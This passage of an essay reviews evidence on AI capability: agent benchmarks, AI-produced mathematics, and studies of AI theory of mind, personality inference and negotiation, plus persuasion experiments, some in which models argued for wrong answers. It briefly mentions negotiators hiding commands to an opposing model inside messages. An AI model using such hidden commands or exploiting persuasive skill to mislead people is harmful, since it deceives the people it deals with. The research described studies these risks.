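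The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, advertisements, report writing, and interactive charts.

Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the American government had restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* noted that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the projects it wasn't tested on.

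Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the latest tests they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. But the model itself must account for much of Fable 5's lead, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had these advantages too. Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 and two and a half times as well as GPT-5.5, although it also had a larger budget.

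### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on one test and 6.3% on the other, which uses freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose, so their greater length does not seem to explain the gap. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours, but failed at some jobs that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

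The type of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while the freelance projects more often involve video, architecture and 3D design. Agents are poor at operating design software and at noticing when something looks wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to turn a scanned floor plan into realistic pictures of a new bathroom. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times its score from human evaluators, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

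GDPval also makes tasks easier than they would be on the job, because it supplies the facts and states what is wanted. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained too, but that is closer to how freelancers work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect on screen, so the Remote Labor Index contains more multimedia work than office workers usually do. A lawyer or an accountant would learn more from GDPval, and an animator from the Remote Labor Index.

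Both tests omit work with other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that need communication between individuals, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, team projects and anything else that requires talking to the client. A system could therefore score perfectly on both and still be useless as a negotiator or therapist.

### How often they get it right

A professional also has to succeed consistently. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then recording how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. It fits a curve of this form:

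chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. In late 2025 METR estimated this horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the same model's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two figures give a k of about 0.58, which puts the 90% horizon at about seven minutes.

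A horizon of almost five hours refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work unsupervised. METR had few long tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the results. The Center for AI Safety found that length makes no difference on freelance projects, which suggests that the curve doesn't carry over to other professions. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

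How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. A surgeon or bookkeeper who got one job in five wrong would soon be out of work, but someone who sends a million persuasive messages can succeed even if nearly all of them fail, as long as the failures don't put people off. A model could therefore be dangerous as a tool for manipulation well before it was reliable enough to work as an accountant.

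### Whether skills rise together

If AI skills tend to improve together, progress in programming or law is also some evidence of progress in fields that nobody has tested. Ilić and Gignac examined this in a 2024 article in the journal *Intelligence*, using 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, and explain it with a general factor:

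score on a test = (weight of the test × general ability) + skill specific to that test

If every pair of 12 tests has a correlation of 0.6, one general factor accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.6) / 12, or about 63%, of the variation in the models' scores. Specific skills and chance account for the rest. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but the gains diminished with size. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects anything like intelligence or only how much a model has learned.

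Epoch AI, the research organisation where Burnham works, also found one main dimension of general capability in benchmark scores. A smaller second dimension marked out models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at mathematics and images. Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness", after the Claude models, which scored highest on it.

The general factor is easy to see in a single family of models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists results for three sizes of the same model on dozens of tests in law-like office work, science, programming and health, and the largest comes first on nearly all of them. There is a similar pattern in progress over time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. Performance mostly improved gradually and across many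 kinds of task, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few, though the study only included tasks that a language model could plausibly do.

Large improvements do happen outside that kind of work. On a test of reading printed scores of string quartets, GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra got 0.84. Astra also did better than Sol on most of Artificial Analysis's tests, but it fell about 45 points behind Sol on the company's version of GDPval, which means it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task where Sol took 45, so it may have done less work on each task rather than lost any ability, though the reason would make no difference to a client.

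A general factor also bears only indirectly on premise 2, because it describes how models compare with each other, whereas premise 2 is about how they compare with people. If models improved by ten points a year at both accounting and animation, but started sixty points further from expert level in animation, they would reach expert level in animation six years later. The correlations make it likely that a model that is better at the tested skills will also be better at an untested one such as negotiation, but they can't show that it is as good as a human negotiator.

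### AI as a scientist

The strongest evidence of AI working beyond expert level is in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is in effect an exam for research mathematicians, with very hard problems whose answers the examiners know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%. Scores from a few months earlier look far lower, partly because of errors in the problem set. OpenAI first reported 35.4% for GPT-5.5, then 72.5% after Epoch corrected the problems.

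Mathematical discoveries test a system on problems whose answers nobody knows yet. The clearest example from Astra concerns prime numbers. Some primes, such as 11 and 13, are two apart, and mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. For more than a decade, the best they could prove was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped to reduce it to 186, and has published the proof. The word "helped" leaves it unclear how much of the work people did.

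On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, containing 372 groups of claimed results on open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of primes, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger statement than this.

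Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a version. Lean can almost entirely rule out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem stated in the paper, and that the theorem is new and worth knowing.

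Humans have to check the other results, and problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more. The three are a tiny share of the 722, but OpenAI found them in only its first check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, because outsiders can't work out its success rate without them.

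Mathematicians also disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, called the release the start of a new era for mathematics. They could all be right, since a proof can be correct and important but badly explained. But explaining results to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and so is choosing which problems are worth solving.

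An earlier false claim is a reason for caution about which results are new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. The 2026 results are much stronger evidence because they come with full proofs, and a computer has checked many of them. It would be surprising if most of the 372 groups turned out to be wrong or already known.

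Research in other fields seldom has anything like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on each paper's central question, and the original researchers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

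Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge answers harshly when they differ from their own. Still, we would expect this contrast with mathematics if models improve most where a computer can check their work. A computer cannot check whether an experiment would settle a question, because the answer may come months later and experts may still disagree about it.

### What "across many professions" can mean now

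In dozens of desk-based occupations, the best systems can now produce a well-specified document that professionals like at least as much as a colleague's work. This ability is much broader than any one person's, and it is enough to support a modest version of premise 2. However, none of these tests shows a system doing a whole job in any of those occupations. In the best published result on complete freelance projects, the system still fails on about 84% of them, though that rate is falling fast.

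A system also doesn't have to meet the four standards in order. In mathematics, AI appears to have made discoveries before it could do everything an ordinary mathematician does. A system might likewise be able to manipulate people without being able to do a politician's or a psychologist's whole job. Writing a persuasive letter or holding a half-hour written conversation is more like one GDPval task than like a career in politics. The broad tests leave out this kind of work, so the evidence for it has to come from tests of how well AI understands and deals with people.

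## Skill at understanding and dealing with people

Premise 3 is that an AI's expertise will include the skills people use to understand and influence others. A psychologist has to work out what patients think and feel, judge what they are likely to do, and help them. A politician has to do much the same with people who want different things, including some who want the politician to fail. Researchers have tested AI on all of these skills, but most thoroughly on those that can be tested with a questionnaire.

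### Reading a person

Psychologists call the ability to track what other people believe, want and feel "theory of mind". *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared 250 people and three language models on standard tests of this ability. In the simplest test, a character leaves the room, somebody moves an object, and the question is where the character will look for it. People and models almost never got this wrong. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining the behaviour of characters in strange stories.

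GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. GPT-4 could tell that the remark would hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it replied that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Strachan and colleagues conclude that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Meta's Llama 2 beat people on the original question, but the correct answer is always "no", and further tests suggested that Llama 2 did well because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

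Most of these tests are public, so the answers might have been in a model's training data. To check, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on them. It can't have been repeating memorized answers, though it may have learned the usual form of the puzzle. The GPT models did badly on versions of the moved-object story with small changes, such as a transparent container. But people also failed half of those versions, so the mistakes don't prove that the models lack something all humans have.

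*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to test whether exposure to language could be enough to produce theory of mind. Researchers check how well a language model's probabilities for different endings of a story account for people's answers. If what a character knows still affects people's answers after allowing for those probabilities, people must be using something besides the patterns of language. When Trott and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, it did better than chance but worse than people, and its probabilities explained only part of what people did. Later models have matched people's scores, but they may not reach their answers the same way.

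Tests of emotional intelligence come closer to a psychologist's work. One item describes a colleague who bursts into tears while telling you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes and must choose among five responses, from sending him away until later in the week to cancelling the meeting. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people. On the test that includes the crying colleague, the models averaged 75% and people 45%.

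The human scores came from the original studies of the tests, whose participants were mostly students, so the models did better than an average student rather than an average therapist. The test designers also based many of the correct answers on psychological theory, which was presumably in the models' training data. Knowing the theory is part of a psychologist's expertise, but it doesn't guarantee a response that helps an upset colleague. Real situations are also more ambiguous than test questions, and the best response in Switzerland or Australia, where researchers developed the tests, may not be best elsewhere.

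Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and gave both versions to 467 people, who scored 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's versions. Most of the new situations didn't closely resemble the old ones. Some of the new questions were far too easy or too hard, so a psychologist would still need to try them out and discard the bad ones. Even so, memorizing the answer key isn't enough to write a plausible emotional dilemma with one best answer.

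### Inferring personality from text

A manipulator would want to know about a particular person, not just people in general. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 users. The models rated each user on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. On average, their ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with the users' own answers to a 100-item questionnaire, where 0 would mean the ratings were useless and 1 would mean they ranked everyone perfectly.

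If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r lets the model pick out the more extraverted of two random users with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.29, that is about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This isn't much use for choosing what to say to one person, but an advertiser with ten million targets could profit from it. Friends did no better in a small comparison. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of the users, and these correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.30 on average. The friends knew the users in other ways too, but they filled in only a ten-item questionnaire, which makes their ratings less precise.

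Newer models seem to do better with speech. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to talk for about a minute each day, for at least two weeks, about that day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5, rated the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem. The models' averaged ratings had a mean correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports, which by the same formula means they would pick out the more troubled of two people about 64% of the time. They were best at detecting negative emotion. Their ratings of antagonism (hostility and similar behaviour towards others) matched other measures of the participants' lives less closely, possibly because people describe their anxiety more openly than their cruelty.

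*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) found that models could also infer ordinary personality traits from diaries and from people saying whatever came to mind. The models' ratings matched people's own ratings at least as well as ratings by people who know them usually do. The University of Michigan says in *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do, but it acknowledges that the study, of just over 160 people, didn't test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on figures from other research.

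There is also evidence that not every current model can judge personality well on request. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, gave weak and inconsistent ratings when simply asked for them. The researchers then trained another small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 80% of the interviews and the speakers' questionnaire scores. On the remaining interviews, its ratings matched the questionnaire scores best for conscientiousness. The correlation was 0.72, enough to identify the more conscientious of two people about three times in four.

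That figure may be too optimistic. The interviews came from five separate studies of firefighters, students, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered injuries or trauma, and other adults. If conscientiousness differs between these groups, a model could score well partly by recognising which group a person belongs to. Results also varied between two training runs, especially for extraversion. But the improvement over simply asking is large, and suggests that a company with its users' conversations and questionnaire results could judge their personalities much better than a general-purpose chatbot can.

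### Predicting what people will do

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants in total. For each experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 answer as many different imaginary Americans would, both with and without the experimental message, and used the difference between the average answers as the forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects. For experiments still unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, the correlation was 0.90, so the accuracy didn't come only from memorized results.

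Those experiments covered many subjects, so it may be fairly easy to guess that one will have a large effect and another almost none. A campaign more often has to choose among, say, twenty messages with the same aim. GPT-4's forecasts were much less accurate for a group of very large studies that made this kind of comparison, although human experts did no better. Average responses are also easier to forecast than individual ones, because individual quirks largely cancel out. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* similarly concludes from research on questionnaires only that GPT-4 can anticipate the answers of groups.

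Binz, Akata and colleagues built a model called Centaur to predict individual choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than ten million choices. Many of the experiments were simple games, such as repeatedly choosing between two slot machines and learning which pays more. They trained Centaur to predict only the words that recorded people's choices, not the instructions.

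Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people it hadn't seen, using the same logarithmic measure of error as in pre-training. The average error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of

e^(−0.44) ≈ 64%, e^(−0.58) ≈ 56% and e^(−0.56) ≈ 57%

for the choice that the person made. Centaur beat the psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on kinds of task that were missing from its training. In a test of logical reasoning, however, the typical probability rose only from about 15% to 19%, so people's answers remained hard to predict.

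Critics accept the predictions but dispute what they mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks whether its results reflect how people think or just what it learned from one dataset. A manipulator who can predict behaviour may not care about explaining it, but the question about the data still matters to them. Few of Centaur's experiments resemble a voter's decision about whether to trust a candidate, and a model that has learned only the habits of people in laboratory games may fail elsewhere.

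### Judging which arguments change minds

A more direct test for a would-be manipulator is predicting whether a particular argument will change a particular person's mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of these replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models read the replies one at a time. Each had to play the person who wrote the post and decide whether the reply had changed its view.

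The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues report the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, a model guessing at random would agree with people half the time, however often it said yes. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, agreed on 58.9% of replies, which gives

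κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.178.

GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.079. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and values between 0 and 0.2 are usually called "slight" agreement.

Models and people both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though this gap is based on roughly sixty cases, about 1% of replies. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, which suggests that asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't help much.

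Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, which is closer to what a persuader does. All eight became more sceptical, and most of their mistakes were now failures to recognise replies that had persuaded the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been the most easily persuaded when playing the poster, but as an observer it wrongly dismissed successful replies in 38% of all its judgements.

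These results weaken premise 3 but don't refute it. The models had only a single post from each poster to go on, and they were compared with the posters themselves, so the results don't show whether a human stranger would have guessed any better. Some of the "failed" replies may have helped to change a mind later in the discussion. Writing a persuasive argument is also a different skill from picking one out. But anyone testing propaganda on simulated voters before sending it out should expect the simulation to be wrong about many individual arguments.

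### Helping a person

Psychologists also have to help people get better, which takes more than correctly identifying how they feel. Schlegel and colleagues mention an early study in which raters found ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum more empathetic than doctors' answers. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5. The study tested only single written answers, so it did not show whether ChatGPT or the doctors could keep a patient's trust over time.

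*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, reports a trial of that kind. The team recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot, a chatbot the team had trained on examples of good therapeutic conversations, for four weeks, while the others waited for access. Among participants who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and symptoms of anxiety fell by 31% in those with anxiety. Both improvements were significantly larger than in the waiting group. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

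The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no group saw a therapist. People on the waiting list knew they were getting no attention, so some of the benefit may have come from simply having something to talk to. Participants reported their own symptoms, and the researchers monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger. The researchers built Therabot to provide therapy, so the result may not hold for a general-purpose chatbot.

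The bond matters as much as the symptoms for the argument about manipulation, because it is evidence that people will confide in a machine for weeks and come to feel that it is on their side. A therapist uses that trust to get a frightened patient to leave the house. Someone with worse motives could use it, along with what the patient has confessed, to sell the patient something or turn them against their family.

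### Dealing with people who want something else

A patient and a therapist mostly want the same outcome, but politicians constantly deal with people who don't share their aims. The best-known test of AI in such a situation uses the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private, can break their promises, and all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes CICERO, an AI player built by a team at Meta. CICERO entered an online league under an alias and played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

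CICERO used one program to predict what the other players would do and choose its moves, and a language model to write messages that fit the plan. To find out which part accounted for its success, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games with human players for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). CICERO kept winning, mainly through strategy, but it had difficulty with both persuasion and deception. A real diplomat can't count on having such a tactical advantage, and the result is little guide to how today's much stronger language models would negotiate.

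Mediation requires understanding several people at once. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tests the Habermas Machine, a mediation system built by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a divisive question. One language model drafts several group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predicted rankings to pick one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

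Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest margin, and the mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals. Group members' views also tended to move closer together after the process. But agreeing on a paragraph about immigration is much easier than agreeing on a law, since nobody in the group loses money, votes or a job because of the paragraph.

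In the largest negotiation experiments, AIs have bargained only with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators tended to get better results, as negotiation theory would predict for humans, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some entrants used tricks that only work on machines, such as hiding commands to the other model in a message. A tournament like this can show which AI negotiators are better than others, but the winner might still do badly against a person, such as a landlord who has decided not to lower the rent.

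### What a politician has besides words

A politician's effectiveness depends on much more than negotiating skill. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson needed Republican votes to overcome a filibuster against the Civil Rights Act, and he worked hard to win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate. An AI might have helped Johnson choose his words. But his influence on Dirksen also depended on his being president, on their years of working together in the Senate, and on his ability to offer Dirksen a large share of the credit for a historic law.

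Reading cannot give an AI system a political office or a history of kept promises. Persuading people to agree with you is also not enough to make them allies, because allies take risks for you and expect you to do the same for them. Accountability also helps politicians, because it makes their promises credible. A senator who breaks a promise to a colleague will need that colleague's vote again next year, and both of them know it. An AI system that can be replaced or retrained next month has much less to lose, so a sensible counterpart would trust its promises less.

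This matters less when the AI works for people who already hold office and have allies. They usually lack the time to study every opponent and talk to every voter, and a language model needs no standing of its own to do either for them.

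## How persuasive language models are compared with people

A system that understands people fairly well may still be poor at influencing them, so premise 3 needs a direct test. Researchers usually give an AI and a person the same task, such as changing a stranger's mind about a policy, and compare the results. The choice of person matters because the argument's conclusion is that AI will manipulate people better than any human could. Doing better than unmotivated survey participants would be poor evidence for that.

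Early AI systems were not clearly more persuasive than people. IBM's Project Debater, which Slonim and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, could make speeches and rebut an opponent's. In its best-known debate, in 2019, it argued for subsidising preschools against the champion debater Harish Natarajan, who won over more of the audience. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, though their article came too early to include much research on chatbots like ChatGPT.

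### Debates with ordinary people

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant. The software randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

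The best-known result is that GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. It is easy to misread this as meaning that GPT-4 changed 64.4% of people's minds. Salvi and colleagues actually estimated that the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side afterwards were 1.812 times as high against this version of GPT-4 as against a human without the information. Those odds convert to

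1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%.

If debates against GPT-4 were paired with debates against humans, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval, converted from odds, is about 56% to 72%.

In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal information moved people's opinions towards its side by 0.36 points more than humans did on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of this lead came from the humans' poor results. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal information, the debates tended to push people further towards the side they had argued themselves. Defending a position in public probably makes people more attached to it, so the same opponents might have done better in an ordinary conversation.

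Without personal information, GPT-4 had no clear lead over humans. Its odds of persuading people were 1.22 times theirs, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.77. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it (p = 0.04), and many people took this as proof that AI can exploit personal data. But Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that this was a calculation error and that the correct p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still beat the humans, but the experiment doesn't establish that the information was why.

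Having six survey answers from their opponents didn't noticeably help the human debaters. GPT-4 with the answers did better than humans with them, which partly fits Hinton's claim that AI does better than people when both can see the target's Facebook page. But six survey answers reveal much less than a Facebook page, and GPT-4 might have been nearly as persuasive without them.

### People with money at stake

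The human debaters had little reason to try hard, since nobody paid them for changing their opponent's mind. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders more when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, and quiz takers earned more for getting them right. Some had a human persuader, some had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. The persuader chatted with the quiz taker about each question and argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

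Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. These percentages include people who would have given that answer anyway, so it's more informative to compare the numbers of correct answers:

| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argues for the correct answer | 78.0% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Persuader argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% correct | 55.1% correct |

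Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right. When a human argued for wrong answers, they got about 8 fewer right in every 100, and when Claude did, about 15 fewer. When the persuaders argued for correct answers, quiz takers got about 8 more right with humans and about 12 more with Claude. Claude's lead over humans was therefore larger when misleading people than when helping them. Even so, quiz takers rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

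Quiz takers also became harder to persuade as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline happened when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had confidently seen through one of its false arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders had no such loss of trust. A real fraudster would try to avoid being exposed this early, but an AI adviser that gave bad advice every day would lose trust in the same way.

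The advantage also depends on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it led when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers may have affected the result.

A quiz also unusually favours a persuader who knows a lot. Most people are not attached to their answers to trivia questions and are glad to hear from someone who seems to know better. But their opinions on immigration or abortion are part of how they see themselves, so a confident stranger is less likely to change them.

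### Why the average was close to zero

Despite results like these, a later meta-analysis found almost no difference between AI and people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction, is

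g = (average result for AI − average result for people) / standard deviation.

The combined effect size (g) was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, AI leads by half a point, with an interval from about one point in favour of people to about two in favour of AI.

The seven studies, found in a search that ended in May 2025, include both the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. But five of the 12 comparisons used the weaker GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message rather than a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average combines situations in which AI did well with others in which it did badly.

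The journal version of *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* tries to work out which features mattered. Its combined model suggests that AI does much better in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But the model estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and the paper warns that it may be fitting noise. The model also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 once other differences are taken into account, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is good evidence against the idea that any AI is more persuasive than any person, but it doesn't show how the best systems of 2026 compare with experts.

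### Champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. They included 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated a position on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader without knowing whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns.

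The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different models in different experiments. The researchers told them to persuade people by giving them information, because an earlier study had found this to be the most effective strategy. The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Group | People | Background | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
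| Random laypeople | 132 | Members of the public from the recruitment website Prolific | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Competitors at world championship level | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 points |

Cash bonuses of £1,000 gave the experts good reason to try, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and each had about five practice conversations with real participants. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead.

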